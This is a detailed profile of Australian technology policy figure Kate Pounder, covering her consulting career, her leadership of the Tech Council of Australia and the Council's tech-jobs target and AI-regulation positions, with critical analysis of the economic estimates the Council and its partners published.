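# Kate Pounder's career in technology policy, consulting and the Tech Council of Australia

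## Her career before the Tech Council

Kate Pounder is an Australian technology policy specialist who was the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, from mid-2021 until 2 February 2024. In that role, she backed the federal government's plan for mandatory guardrails on AI development, according to iTnews' *The Tech Council of Australia CEO steps down*. Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Australian lobbying machine takes shape with Kate Pounder hire* reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, hired her for policy work in Australia some time after she left the council.

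The Tech Council of Australia (the Council) is the peak body for technology companies operating in the country, meaning that it represents the whole industry to government. InnovationAus listed Atlassian, Google Australia and Microsoft Australia among the Council's 25 foundation members. In POPSUGAR Australia's interview *Kate Pounder Grew Up in a Country Town Without Internet*, Pounder described the Council's work as researching technology trends, proposing policy, and helping industry, government and the community understand each other. She is easy to confuse with Kate Cornick, who became the Council's chief executive in May 2026, according to CSIRO's *Dr Kate Cornick*.

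Most public information about Pounder's earlier career comes from short biographical notes and notices of her appointments. The subjects of such notes usually supply the text, and that seems to have happened here. AICD, the Australian institute for company directors, published a note on her while she ran the Council, and the Sydney museum group Powerhouse later issued a media release when she joined its board of trustees. Both contain nearly the same sentence about her passion for "growing Australia's tech sector, creating new jobs and businesses", so where they agree, they probably amount to one account. Such notes are decent evidence of the posts a person held, but poor evidence of how well she did the work or whether it changed anything.

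### Fifteen years in technology policy

AICD says Pounder worked in technology policy for 15 years before she went into consulting, at the federal government, Network Ten, National ICT Australia (NICTA) and the Australian Industry Group (Ai Group). *Kate Pounder*, a profile from ATN, a network of Australian universities, also gives 15 years but leaves out NICTA. The notes don't include the order or dates of the four jobs.

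Pounder's years in government are the least clearly described part of her early career, and no biographical note names a department. Consultancy.com.au's *Technology Council of Australia names Kate Pounder as inaugural CEO* (2021) refers to a public service background in media and broadcasting. That would fit with a job at Network Ten, a commercial free-to-air television network, because broadcasters depend on licences and spectrum that government controls and so have reason to employ people who understand communications policy. Powerhouse records only a "technology policy" role for her time there.

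At NICTA, a research institute for information and communications technology, Pounder helped to commercialise new technologies, according to Powerhouse. In a research institute, that generally means turning laboratory results into licences, products or new companies. According to an opinion article in Technology Decisions, NICTA produced ten times the national average of new companies for every $100 million invested. The article was written to argue for more research spending, though, and the figure covers the whole institute. The technologies Pounder worked on are not on record.

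By June 2013 Pounder was Principal Adviser – Technology and Public Policy at Ai Group, an employers' association. Ai Group's *Technology Investment and Productivity in Australian businesses* (2013) gives her that title and lists her as principal contact person. She may not have written the report, but she was probably close to the work. In Ai Group's *Opening statement to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee* (2024), its representative called it "a peak national employer association", so Pounder had worked for one peak body before she ran another. When the Council launched in 2021, InnovationAus wrote that she had held "senior executive roles" at AlphaBeta, McKinsey and Ai Group, but her title at Ai Group in 2013 was that of an adviser.

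The report gives a fair idea of what the job involved. Ai Group surveyed nearly 350 chief executives, ran seven discussion groups with business leaders and interviewed three innovative firms in depth. It wanted to know whether companies that bought new technology became more productive, and whether they were ready for the high-speed broadband that governments of both parties had promised. Of the businesses that invested in new technology in 2012, 33 per cent reported better labour productivity, against 16 per cent of those that did not invest. Ai Group called this a link, which does not show that the investment caused the improvement. Well-run firms may both invest more and improve faster, and Ai Group conceded something close to this when it discussed the executives' expectations for 2013. Fewer than half of the companies felt confident that they could take advantage of high-speed broadband,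 though 70 per cent of large firms did, compared with 40 per cent of medium-sized ones.

Its recommendations included a national workforce skills strategy for the digital economy, a standing taskforce of government and industry leaders on digital productivity, fewer barriers to crowd-sourced equity funding, and lower compliance costs for business. A federal training fund helped pay for the project, which was typical of an industry association's work in combining a survey of members with requests to government.

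### McKinsey, AlphaBeta and Accenture

Pounder then moved into consulting. According to Consultancy.com.au, by August 2021 she had spent three years at McKinsey & Company, the management consultancy, two and a half years at AlphaBeta, a much smaller economic advisory firm, and sixteen months at Accenture, the consulting and technology services multinational that bought AlphaBeta.

| Employer | Estimated dates | Titles in the sources |
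|---|---|---|
| Federal government, Network Ten, NICTA, Ai Group (order unknown) | about 1999 to late 2014 | Principal Adviser at Ai Group, June 2013 |
| McKinsey & Company | about October 2014 to October 2017 | consultant |
| AlphaBeta | about October 2017 to April 2020 | director; partner |
| Accenture | about April 2020 to August 2021 | managing director |

All of these dates except the one in June 2013 are estimates. They could easily be off by a few months either way, because the reported durations look rounded and she may have started at the Council some weeks before the public announcement. Two independent details are consistent with the estimates. The Ai Group report places her in a policy job sixteen months before the estimated move to McKinsey, and iTnews reported that she was a managing director at Accenture for "close to a year and a half".

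The sources disagree more about Pounder's rank at McKinsey than about dates. Consultancy.com.au wrote that "she among others led the firm's Australian public sector practice", which could mean that she was one of several leaders or that the practice was one of several things she led. In Balance the Grind's *Balancing the Grind with Kate Pounder, CEO at Technology Council of Australia*, she said that she had worked for McKinsey "as a consultant", and ATN uses the same word. Without better evidence that she led the practice, it is safer to describe her as a consultant.

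The August 2021 notice gives her title at AlphaBeta as "director", but nearly every other source, including her own summary, gives it as "partner". These may be different ranks, or she may have risen from one to the other. Capital Brief wrote that she and Andrew Charlton, later assistant minister for the digital economy, "built" the firm and sold it to Accenture. This suggests she was a founder, which is doubtful because AlphaBeta published a report on automation for Google in 2017, probably before she joined, going by the estimated dates. She more likely helped a young firm to grow. ATN mentions projects on labour market and training reform, and no other source is more specific about her work there.

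Neither the notes, the appointment notices nor her interviews give a degree or a university.

### What AlphaBeta produced

AlphaBeta had offices in Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Singapore. Part of its business was writing economic reports on policy questions, commissioned by companies, industry groups and public agencies. Each report provided an estimate, usually shown as one large number on the cover.

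AlphaBeta's *Australia's Digital Opportunity* (2019) is a good example of the firm's work and, by the estimated dates, falls within Pounder's time there. The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), an association of online platforms, commissioned it. The cover put the contribution of the "tech sector" to the economy at A$122 billion a year, or 6.6 per cent of GDP.

Official statistics do not list technology as a single industry, so AlphaBeta had to define it. It started with firms whose main business is information technology, including telecommunications companies, data processors, search portals and designers of computer systems. These firms contributed $69 billion directly, or 3.8 per cent of GDP. AlphaBeta then added $53 billion in indirect contributions, counting the wages of technology professionals in other industries and the profits that digital activity makes possible there. The total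 may be too low because it excludes the productivity gains that other businesses get from software.

By AlphaBeta's total, technology would be the sixth largest industry in Australia if it were counted as a single industry, ahead of manufacturing and agriculture. AlphaBeta acknowledged in a note that the comparison was inexact because its total included parts of other industries. A bank programmer's output, for example, counts towards finance in the national accounts and towards technology in AlphaBeta's total. The other industries in the ranking get no such addition. Without the indirect part, the technology sector would be more than two-fifths smaller.

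AlphaBeta also estimated that Australian technology would contribute $207 billion a year by 2030 if its direct contribution rose to the level of leading countries. It noted that this contribution was about 40 per cent higher in Britain and the United States. Catching up accounts for roughly $50 billion of the increase, and the rest is presumably growth that AlphaBeta expected anyway. The estimate measures the size of the gap but does not establish that any particular policy would close it, although the report recommended several, including research incentives, easier access to foreign talent, and regulation that is "pragmatic and globally consistent".

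DIGI had a stake in that last item because Australian governments were then considering new rules for digital platforms. AlphaBeta warned in the report that badly designed regulation could reduce the benefits it had estimated. The client's interest matters more for which questions the study covered. The study estimates that consumers gain $44 billion a year from free and cheaper digital services, but its headline results include no matching dollar figure for harm. This doesn't make the $122 billion wrong. AlphaBeta disclosed who paid and set out the components, so a reader can accept the $69 billion and dispute the rest.

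AlphaBeta's *Future Skills* (2018), commissioned by Google, is closer to the labour market and training work that ATN associates with Pounder. In it, AlphaBeta set out to estimate how much more Australians would have to learn by 2040 as automation changed their jobs. To measure how fast jobs change, it used O*NET, an American database that breaks occupations down into tasks. For each of 348 occupations, it compared the time workers spent on some 2,000 activities in 2006 and in 2016, added up the changes regardless of direction, and halved the total to avoid double counting. If a secretary moves a tenth of the week from typing to event planning, the two changes add up to 20 per cent, but only 10 per cent of the job is different.

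On this measure, the average Australian job changed by 18 per cent in ten years. Butchers' work changed by only 6 per cent, while architects' work changed by 42 per cent, largely because software took over much of the drawing. AlphaBeta also simulated job moves using a long-running Australian household survey, and in the simulation the average worker changed occupation 2.4 times by 2040. It combined the two results and concluded that a future worker would need about 32,000 hours of education and training over a lifetime, up from 24,000. Most of the extra learning would happen at work, and the share of learning that people do after the age of 21 would rise from 19 to 41 per cent.

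The figures look more exact than the method allows. American task data may not describe Australian jobs well. The projection to 2040 also relies on the decade to 2016, so it assumes that change will continue at roughly the same pace, which was a large assumption for a 2018 forecast about automation. The broader finding, a shift towards more training in mid-career, depends much less on that assumption than the 8,000-hour figure does.

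AlphaBeta also wrote such reports for public bodies. *Digital Innovation* (2018), commissioned by Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO, estimated the possible gain from digital innovation at $315 billion over a decade. Like the DIGI report a year later, it measured how far Australia trailed comparable countries and put a dollar value on the gap. The last chapter explained how Data61 could help close that gap.

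The opening pages of all three reports credit AlphaBeta as a firm and name none of its staff as authors, so Pounder's role in them, if any, is undocumented. A partner or director in a small firm could have led any of these projects, sold it to the client, or had no involvement in it.

Even less is on record about Pounder's sixteen months at Accenture. Her title was managing director, but no project of hers is named. Accenture produced the economic research that the Council released at its launch in August 2021. Like the DIGI report, the research combined direct and indirect contributions, which it put at $167 billion, or 8.5 per cent of GDP, according to Consultancy.com.au. It is not on record whether Pounder, who later quoted from the study, had worked on it.

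## Leading the Tech Council from 2021 to 2024

Pounder was the Council's founding chief executive, but the idea came from Alex McCauley, who ran StartupAUS, an advocacy group for young technology companies. Business News Australia's *Tech Council names Atlassian co-founder Scott Farquhar as new chair* dates the idea to 2020 and calls the Council his "brainchild". InnovationAus credited McCauley with bringing the foundation members together and wrote that the Council had "recruited" Pounder. Robyn Denholm, who chaired Tesla, became the Council's first chair. The board included co-founders of Atlassian, Afterpay and Canva, a former federal minister and a former Queensland minister. Several of these people could probably have got a meeting with a minister without Pounder's help, so it is hard to separate her influence from theirs.

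When the Tech Council of Australia launched in August 2021, it announced that it wanted one million people to work in tech jobs by 2025, tech to contribute $250 billion a year to the economy by 2030, and Australia to be the best place to start and grow a global company. It also took over the work of StartupAUS.

The Council grew from about two dozen members to 100 in just under eight weeks, and from one full-time employee to 15 in eighteen months. Membership grew slowly after that, to more than 160 in October 2023 and more than 170 in August 2026, according to *Australia's tech workforce nears 1 million amid AI* (Tarre, 2026). Its members included large employers from outside the industry, such as Woolworths and the Commonwealth Bank. The Council had its first piece of research ready on the day it launched.

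### The $167 billion estimate

The $167 billion estimate, equal to 8.5 per cent of GDP, comes from the Tech Council of Australia's *The economic contribution of Australia's tech sector* and covers the 2020–21 financial year. The Council commissioned the study from Accenture, Pounder's previous employer. Accenture was also a "new member" of the Council by October 2021, according to *TCA releases tech job creation roadmap* (Bushell-Embling, 2021). These ties are a good reason to check the method, which Accenture outlined in an appendix.

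The direct part of the estimate is $76 billion. Accenture included much the same kinds of technology firms as AlphaBeta had, plus online retail and wholesale trade, so part of what a shop earns from selling shoes on its website counts as technology.

The indirect part, $92 billion, is technology's share of the output of all other industries, which Accenture estimated from data on wages and incomes. The appendix gives no formula. The idea is presumably that if technology staff earn a tenth of the wages in banking, about a tenth of banking's output belongs to technology. (The two parts add up to $168 billion because of rounding.)

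Accenture's total for 2018–19 was $124 billion, very close to the $122 billion in AlphaBeta's 2019 study for DIGI. But AlphaBeta counted $69 billion of its total as direct, while Accenture counted only $52 billion, so the boundary between the technology sector and the rest of the economy clearly depends a lot on the method.

The claim that technology was Australia's third largest industry, just behind mining and finance, depended on counting indirect effects. On the direct figure alone, technology would have come eleventh, between retail and wholesale trade. Accenture, like AlphaBeta, acknowledged in a note that such a ranking was inexact. Capital Brief's *Tech sector contributed $249b to economy in FY25* reports that in the Council's newer estimate, for 2024–25, technology came second with indirect effects and ninth without them.

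People also choose between the figures to suit their argument. The foreword to Microsoft's *Harnessing the hidden value* (2023) puts the direct sector at 3.8 per cent of GDP in Australia, against 10.2 per cent in the United States and 8.1 per cent in Britain. So 8.5 per cent is useful for arguing that the industry is already large, and 3.8 per cent for arguing that it lags behind. HSBC's chief economist in Australia used a much narrower definition and put the "core" technology sector at 0.8 per cent, according to ShareCafe's *Australia's Tech Sector Drives Economic Growth*.

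Accenture also defined tech jobs broadly. It counted everyone who worked in the technology industries, whatever their role, plus people in other industries whose occupation was on a list that ranged from software programmers to graphic designers and electronics engineers. By this definition, a receptionist at a software company has a tech job, and so does a web designer at a supermarket chain, but the supermarket's receptionist does not. Accenture counted 861,000 people, compared with AlphaBeta's count of 580,000 two years earlier. Accenture put the growth in 2020 at about 65,000 jobs, so most of the difference must come from the definitions.

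The Council was less careful with these numbers than Accenture. In the launch release, Pounder said that Australia had more software engineers and developers than hairdressers, plumbers or high school teachers, which is true of each occupation separately. She then added, "That's 1 in 16 working Australians," but that ratio is for all 861,000 tech workers. Accenture counted 151,000 programmers, or about one worker in 86. Denholm compared the 66 per cent growth in tech jobs since 2005 with average growth of 27 per cent, but Accenture put the average at 35 per cent.

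### The tech jobs target

By March 2022 the Council had replaced its first jobs goal with a larger one and a later deadline: 1.2 million people in tech jobs by 2030. The Labor opposition adopted this goal on 24 March, two months before the federal election. In *Labor Targets 1.2 Million Tech Jobs by 2030* (2022), opposition leader Anthony Albanese and Ed Husic, who became industry and science minister after Labor won, promised to build on the Council's work and repeated its figures of 861,000 jobs and $167 billion. Denholm joined Albanese for the announcement, according to the Tech Council of Australia.

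Some critics thought the target was too easy. ACS, the professional association for technology workers, argued in *Australia's politicians need to think bigger about tech* (2022) that the workforce would reach 1.2 million by 2027 anyway if it kept growing at 5.4 per cent a year. Startup Daily pointed out in *Labor unveils a tech jobs pledge* that if the Council met its earlier goal of one million by 2025, Labor's pledge required only 40,000 more jobs a year after that. The sector had added 65,000 a year during the pandemic.

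The Tech Council of Australia's *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission from October, put the tech workforce at over 935,000 and forecast a need for "another 600,000 people" by 2030. A workforce of 1.2 million would be only about 265,000 larger. The rest of the 600,000 would replace people who retire or leave the industry.

The Tech Council of Australia's *Getting to 1.2 million*, its August 2022 roadmap, forecast that employers would need 653,000 additional workers. Of these, 314,000 would replace people who left, according to Information Age's *Government commits to industry-backed jobs plan*. The remaining 339,000 matches the increase needed to go from 861,000 workers to 1.2 million.

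| | Roadmap, August 2022 | Submission, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting workforce | 861,000 | 935,000 |
| Extra jobs needed to reach 1.2 million | 339,000 | 265,000 |
| Replacements for people who leave | 314,000 | about 335,000 (by subtraction) |
| People who must enter | 653,000 | about 600,000 |

The number of replacements should have fallen between the two dates because less time remained until 2030, but it rose, so the 600,000 was probably an old round number. Husic was already using it in August 2022, when FST Media reported that the requirement had "blown out" from about 360,000. The target had not changed, but 360,000 was the number of extra jobs and 600,000 was the number of people to hire. The 935,000 figure also predates October 2023, since FST Media's *Australia on track to deliver 1.2 million tech jobs by 2030 target* (2023) dates it to February of that year. If departures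 are spread evenly over the years, the number still needed in October 2023 was nearer 540,000.

A more useful figure in the roadmap, which got less attention, is the 186,000 people that new policies and training had to supply. The Council expected the other 467,000 of the 653,000 to join the industry under "business-as-usual approaches", enough to cover all the departures and bring the workforce to just over one million by 2030.

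The latest official count is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Digital Technology Jobs Update* (2026), a briefing for ministers. Using the Council's definition, the department counted 999,053 tech jobs in February 2026, or 6.8 per cent of all employment. About 310,000 were technical jobs in technology industries, 129,000 were other jobs in those industries, and 560,000 were technical jobs in other industries. The count had been 979,199 in November 2025, so the Council narrowly missed its original goal of one million by 2025.

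The workforce has grown by about 2.9 per cent a year since August 2022, when the department counted 903,986 workers. ACS defines technology workers differently, but its forecast of 1.2 million by 2027 now looks much too high. The target was also harder to reach than its critics thought, and meeting it by the end of 2030 would take growth of nearly 4 per cent a year.

The department projected that the workforce would be about 71,000 short in 2030, based on average growth over the previous eight quarters. It also made a far more optimistic projection, based on the previous four quarters, in which the country reaches 1.2 million by the May quarter of 2027. That date is hard to reconcile with the department's own figures, which show that the count rose by about 42,000 in the year to February 2026. At that pace, the remaining 201,000 jobs would take almost five years. The department is ending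 its updates because of changes to the official labour force survey, so the February figure may be the last in the series.

Comparisons with 2021 are less reliable than comparisons with 2022. Accenture put about 250,000 tech workers outside the technology industries, less than a third of the total, while the department now puts 56 per cent there. Such a large shift in five years is unlikely, so the method of classifying workers probably changed, which may also have affected the total.

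### What the government adopted

Labor almost certainly took the target from the Council, since Albanese and Husic named the Council when they announced it. What the target changed is much less clear. The main measures in their announcement were 465,000 free places at TAFE, the public vocational colleges, and 20,000 extra university places, and both covered other areas of skills shortage as well as technology. Still, the target became more than a campaign promise, because the department made growth in tech jobs one of its performance measures. In 2025 the department had to report that it was not on track to meet the target, according to Information Age's *Australia not on track to meet 2030 tech jobs target*. The Australian Council of Trade Unions also endorsed the target jointly with the Council, which O'Connor welcomed in *ACTU and Tech Council agreement*.

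The Council has a weaker claim to credit for the Skills in Demand visa, which the government announced in December 2023 to replace its main temporary visa for skilled workers. One of the new visa's pathways is for specialists earning at least $135,000 a year, according to KPMG (2023). Pounder welcomed "the adoption of the TCA's recommendation" for this pathway, according to techpartner.news' *Tech Council of Australia backs government's new migration strategy*. She mentioned in particular its route to permanent residency and its seven-day standard for processing applications. InnovationAus later listed the whole visa among the proposals she had won support for.

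CEDA, an economic policy think tank, also claimed credit, saying that it had "significantly influenced" the migration strategy and had consistently argued for a fast track for highly skilled migrants. According to the University of Sydney's *Skills in Demand visa a triple win* (2023), two academics, Stephen Clibborn and Chris Wright, had proposed a "mobility visa" that would make workers less dependent on a single employer, and the government acknowledged their proposal in the strategy. The Council was probably one of several groups that pushed for the specialist pathway, and there is no sign that it designed the whole visa. The visa took effect in December 2024, ten months after Pounder left.

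The best evidence of Pounder's personal influence is Husic's *Statement on Kate Pounder*, in which he praised her "influential role in our government's decision to set a target" when she resigned. He was in a position to know, because he had announced the target with Albanese, and he named a particular decision, which such tributes usually don't. But ministers rarely criticise a departing lobbyist, especially if they will keep dealing with her organisation. Husic also had no reason to compare her part with those of Denholm, McCauley or the rest of the board. His statement is good evidence that she was involved and that he valued her work, but it can't establish that Labor would have chosen a different target without her, or that the target created any jobs.

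### Resignation and later posts

The Council announced Pounder's resignation on 22 January 2024, and her last day was 2 February. Brandon How's *Tech Council chief Kate Pounder steps down* reported that she was leaving to stay in Canberra because of a family health matter. Ryan Black, the head of policy, filled in until Damian Kassabgi, a former Afterpay and Uber executive, took over in mid-2024. iTnews' *Former Afterpay, Uber exec lands at the TCA* reported Kassabgi's appointment. Kate Cornick succeeded him in May 2026.

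Pounder later joined the board of trustees of Powerhouse. In the Powerhouse announcement, she continued to promote tech careers and predicted that one million Australians would have tech jobs by 2025. ATN lists her among its members as a "thought-leader" from the technology sector, but gives no date or description of the role. Her most recent post seems to be a policy job at OpenAI, which Capital Brief reported. OpenAI is now a member of the Council, according to Information Age's *Tech Council nabs LaunchVic boss Kate Cornick as new CEO*.

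## How AI regulation became part of the job

The Tech Council of Australia's founding goals covered jobs, economic output and start-ups, and did not mention AI. On 1 June 2023 the federal government opened a consultation, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", on whether the country had the right rules. In a statement the same day, the Council mentioned that it was already a partner in the National AI Centre's Responsible AI Network and sat on the expert reference group for a University of Technology Sydney (UTS) research project on AI regulation. Until then, the Council seems to have worked on AI policy mainly through other organisations' projects. Over the next five months it produced a study and two submissions of its own.

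### What Pounder said

In the June statement, Pounder called it "a common misconception that AI in Australia is unregulated". She said Australia had no law specifically about AI, but its laws on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection, intellectual property and workplace safety applied to it. She also thought it was time to "start the discussion on whether stronger governance regimes are needed", but did not commit to supporting them. She praised Husic's plan to check how well existing laws worked before looking for gaps.

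She was more specific in an interview for Digital Nation's *What gaps need to be addressed for AI regulation*, while the consultation was still open. She said the gaps were in uses of AI that lawmakers had never contemplated, and named privacy and copyright as the main areas. Australia had not properly updated its Privacy Act in years. AI depends on data, so she thought poor privacy rules would make it harder to get accurate and fair results.

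Her argument about copyright is more contentious. Copyright law assumes that creative work is scarce and that people need an incentive to produce it. She said AI was "almost totally flipping the economics of that equation". She then argued that people who care about fair and representative AI should not want to stop developers from training it on diverse data.

This argument is plausible but incomplete. If developers can train only on text that is old, free or cheap to license, their models will contain less information about people whose writing is recent and expensive to license. But developers can also pay for diverse data, which Pounder did not discuss in the published interview. Some of the Council's members had a stake in the issue. Google had argued that Australian copyright law stifled innovation because it gave companies no exception for mining websites to train AI, according to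 InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*.

### The $115 billion estimate

In July 2023, the Tech Council of Australia and Microsoft published *Australia's Generative AI opportunity*. It estimated that generative AI (which produces text, images or code) could add between $45 billion and $115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030. Accenture prepared the research, according to SBS's *How AI tools could add $115 billion a year to Australia's economy*. Microsoft sells generative AI, so it stood to gain from the faster adoption that the study recommended.

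Like AlphaBeta's earlier work on automation, the study used O*NET, the American database of job tasks. The analysts first set aside tasks that don't involve language, such as moving goods. These tasks take up about 30 per cent of working time. For each remaining task, they asked whether it involves dealing with another person, whether it is non-routine or poorly defined, and whether law, ethics or custom requires a human to do it. If all three answers were no, they assumed AI could automate the task. If one was yes, they assumed AI could help a person do it, and if two or more were yes, they assumed AI would bring no benefit. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, did part of the sorting, and people checked a random sample of its answers. By these rules, AI could automate 22 per cent of working time and assist with another 22 per cent.

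The analysts then had to guess how much of this would happen by 2030. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet in Australia and assumed that generative AI in 2023 was about as far along as the internet had been in 1987, 1990 or 1993.

| | Slow adoption | Medium adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching year for the internet | 1987 | 1990 | 1993 |
| Share of suitable working time that uses AI by 2030 | 13% | 21% | 33% |
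| Gain from higher productivity | $30 billion | $55 billion | $80 billion |
| Gain from better quality | $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| Gain from new products and services | $5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Total per year | $45 billion | $75 billion | $115 billion |

The study summarised the split as 70 per cent productivity, 20 per cent quality and 10 per cent new products, which is roughly right in all three scenarios. In each, a percentage point of adoption is worth about $3.5 billion a year, so the wide range comes almost entirely from the guess about adoption. The analysts also assumed that AI in 2030 would be about as capable as it was in 2023. That was wrong by 2026, and correcting it would raise the estimated share of work that AI can do.

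The analysts estimated the productivity gain by assuming that workers would put most of the time they saved into other useful work. A worker who saves 10 per cent of their hours and redirects nine-tenths of them becomes about 9 per cent more productive. The analysts set the redirected share at zero for telemarketers, the most exposed occupation, and at 100 per cent for caretakers, the least exposed, then drew a curve between them to set the share for other occupations. The average was 93 per cent.

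The estimate of the quality gain has the weakest basis. The analysts valued each hour of AI-assisted work at an extra 20 per cent of the wage, because AlphaBeta had found in 2016 that work that cannot be automated pays 20 per cent more than work that can. That premium compares different kinds of work, so it is not evidence that an hour of the same person's work becomes 20 per cent more valuable with help from AI.

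The estimate for new products was about $5 billion in revenue. This was 2.3 per cent of the $220 billion forecast for the global generative AI software market, matching Australia's share of the world's billion-dollar start-ups.

A second method, borrowed from three American economists, gave $85 billion for medium adoption, compared with $75 billion in the main model. The similar results are mildly reassuring, but both calculations seem to use the same adoption rate, so comparing them can't test that rate, which is the most important assumption.

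OpenAI also used the $115 billion figure in a 2025 blueprint for the Australian economy. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, called the evidence for it thin in the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025), and argued that economies take decades to absorb such a technology. He cited studies finding that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for less than 5 per cent of working hours and with a productivity gain below 1 per cent. The slow scenario, worth $45 billion, requires AI to be used in about 6 per cent of all working time by 2030. The fast scenario, worth $115 billion, requires about 15 per cent, so Gal's figures fit the slow one much better. Use has probably grown since. The payroll company ADP found that 44 per cent of Australian workers used AI several times a week, according to Dynamic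 Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, though that counts people, not hours.

The analysts described their adoption scenarios as a guide "rather than a definitive forecast", but Microsoft and the Council publicised the results less carefully. Microsoft's *Generative AI could contribute $115 billion annually to Australia's economy by 2030* gives only the highest figure in its title. In October the Council gave the New South Wales inquiry the full range, but said that generative AI "is forecast to add" it. In March 2024, after Pounder had left, the Council confirmed to the same inquiry that the study was not peer reviewed.

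### The case against an AI Act

The Council made its case about regulation in a submission to the federal consultation, which closed on 4 August, and again in October in a submission to the New South Wales parliamentary inquiry. Several sentences appear in both submissions.

Pounder had argued that general laws already cover AI. In October the Tech Council of Australia added that specialist regulators covered many of the riskier products. For example, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, had already published guidance on medical software. The Council also argued that the risks of AI depend on how it is used. A company that uses AI for its own paperwork creates very different risks from a hospital that uses it in surgery, so the Council wanted regulators to concentrate on the uses that could do most harm. It called this a risk-based approach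 and noted that this did not mean zero risk.

The Council admitted there were gaps. Regulators had not made clear how existing laws applied to AI or how they would enforce them. Responsibility was also unclear when one company built a system, another supplied the data and a third used it. No one coordinated AI policy nationally, and privacy and copyright law were out of date.

To fill these gaps, the Council wanted clearer guidance from existing regulators, reform of particular laws, and a body of technical, legal, academic and industry experts to advise government. It opposed a single AI Act and a single AI regulator. It argued that adding a new Act to existing laws would cause confusion and, along with tighter copyright rules, could drive investment offshore. It also argued that a new regulator would concentrate expertise in one place when every regulator needed some. The Council's October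 submission gave no figures for the investment at risk.

Its main analogy was with manufacturing. Factories make many kinds of products for many uses, and Australia has never had one Act covering all manufacturing. Instead, the TGA regulates medical products, food authorities enforce food standards, and the consumer regulator handles product safety.

The analogy supports a role for specialist regulators, but it is weaker as an argument against a general AI law. Manufacturers have duties that apply across industries, because consumer law lets the government set mandatory standards for goods and ban unsafe ones. Many products, including most medicines and new car models, also need approval before they can be sold. The general laws on the Council's list, such as consumer and discrimination law, work mostly after someone has been harmed.

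AI models are also unlike most finished products, because thousands of businesses can build on the same one. Industrial chemicals are a closer comparison, since a single chemical may end up in paint, plastics and cleaning products. Australia has a single Act for them, the Industrial Chemicals Act 2019, which requires importers and manufacturers to register and imposes heavier duties for chemicals that pose greater risks. This risk-based law for one broad technology is close to what the Council said would be counterproductive for AI.

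### What the critics wanted

The closest critics were at UTS, where the Council was advising the research project on AI regulation. In *Do we need a new law for AI?*, Santow, Davis and Farthing agreed with Pounder that existing laws apply to AI, and thought a large part of the problem was that no one enforced them consistently. They mainly disagreed with her about how much the law had to change. They wanted reform, starting with privacy law, and considered it particularly urgent for facial recognition. They argued that Australian law should protect people from AI at least as well as European law does, even if it takes a different form. They also proposed an AI Commissioner to give independent advice to government and business, similar to the expert body that the Council wanted.

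Reset Tech Australia, a policy organisation, disagreed with the Council more sharply. Its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* supported a risk-based approach but opposed voluntary rules and rules that industry and government write together. Reset wanted regulators or legislators to set strict criteria for risk, because companies would otherwise have a reason to understate their products' risks. It also wanted a precautionary approach, whereas the Council's October submission had warned that "premature regulatory intervention" could hurt start-ups in particular and asked for regulation with a "bias to innovation and growth". The Council preferred technical standards partly because they are easier to update than legislation, which is a fair point but doesn't address Reset's concern about companies assessing their own risk.

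### Which risks the Council discussed

In October the Council borrowed a list of AI risks from the same UTS institute, with three categories: system failures, such as bias or poor security; malicious or misleading use, such as misinformation and cyberattacks; and excessive or reckless use, such as facial recognition that erodes privacy. The list did not include loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people can't easily stop it. Academics who wanted stronger laws had drawn up the categories, so the omission is weak evidence about the industry in particular.

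The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) recorded concerns that others had raised in 2023 about "potentially dangerous frontier models", meaning the most capable ones, and about catastrophic harms. None of Pounder's known public statements mentions loss of control or catastrophic risk. She may well have had views on both, but she spoke publicly about AI mainly as a question of consumer protection, data and investment.

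### The interim response and the guardrails

The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024, after receiving more than 500 submissions. It concluded that existing law "likely does not sufficiently address known risks" from AI, and in particular does too little to prevent harm before it happens. It said it would consider mandatory guardrails for people developing or deploying AI in high-risk settings, and possibly extra duties for frontier models. Industry groups had mostly preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones. The government did not choose between them. King & Wood Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* noted that the response also left open which systems the guardrails would cover and what counted as high risk.

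The Council got part of what it had asked for. The government adopted a risk-based approach, promised to leave low-risk uses largely alone and set up a temporary expert group, although the group's job was to help design the guardrails. But the government disagreed with the Council's argument to the New South Wales inquiry that the existing framework could deal with AI if regulators had expert guidance.

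The Council announced Pounder's resignation five days after the interim response. iTnews reported that she had backed the plan for mandatory guardrails, which can only have meant this early commitment to consider them. Her support broadly fits the Council's position. The Council had accepted in its federal submission that some new "guardrails and regulations" were necessary, but it objected to putting them in a single Act.

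The detailed proposal came on 5 September 2024, seven months after she left. Its ten guardrails included managing risks, testing models before and after release, keeping humans able to intervene, telling people when they were dealing with AI, and letting them challenge its decisions. The government offered three ways to make the guardrails law: changing existing laws, passing a framework law that would adapt existing laws, or passing a separate AI Act. According to its *TCA Summary*, the Tech Council of Australia, by then led by Damian Kassabgi, welcomed the proposal and favoured options that used established regulators. It asked where the threshold for high risk would be, whether companies would assess themselves, and how enforcement would work.

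Pounder returned to AI regulation in 2025 as OpenAI's policy liaison in Australia. She told Capital Brief that the company should contribute to policy reviews and that Australian decision makers should "get to question them directly". That August she wrote to the industry department about an upcoming OpenAI announcement and invited a comment from Tim Ayres, Husic's successor as minister, according to emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). This was ordinary publicity work and is not evidence that she lobbied against the guardrails.

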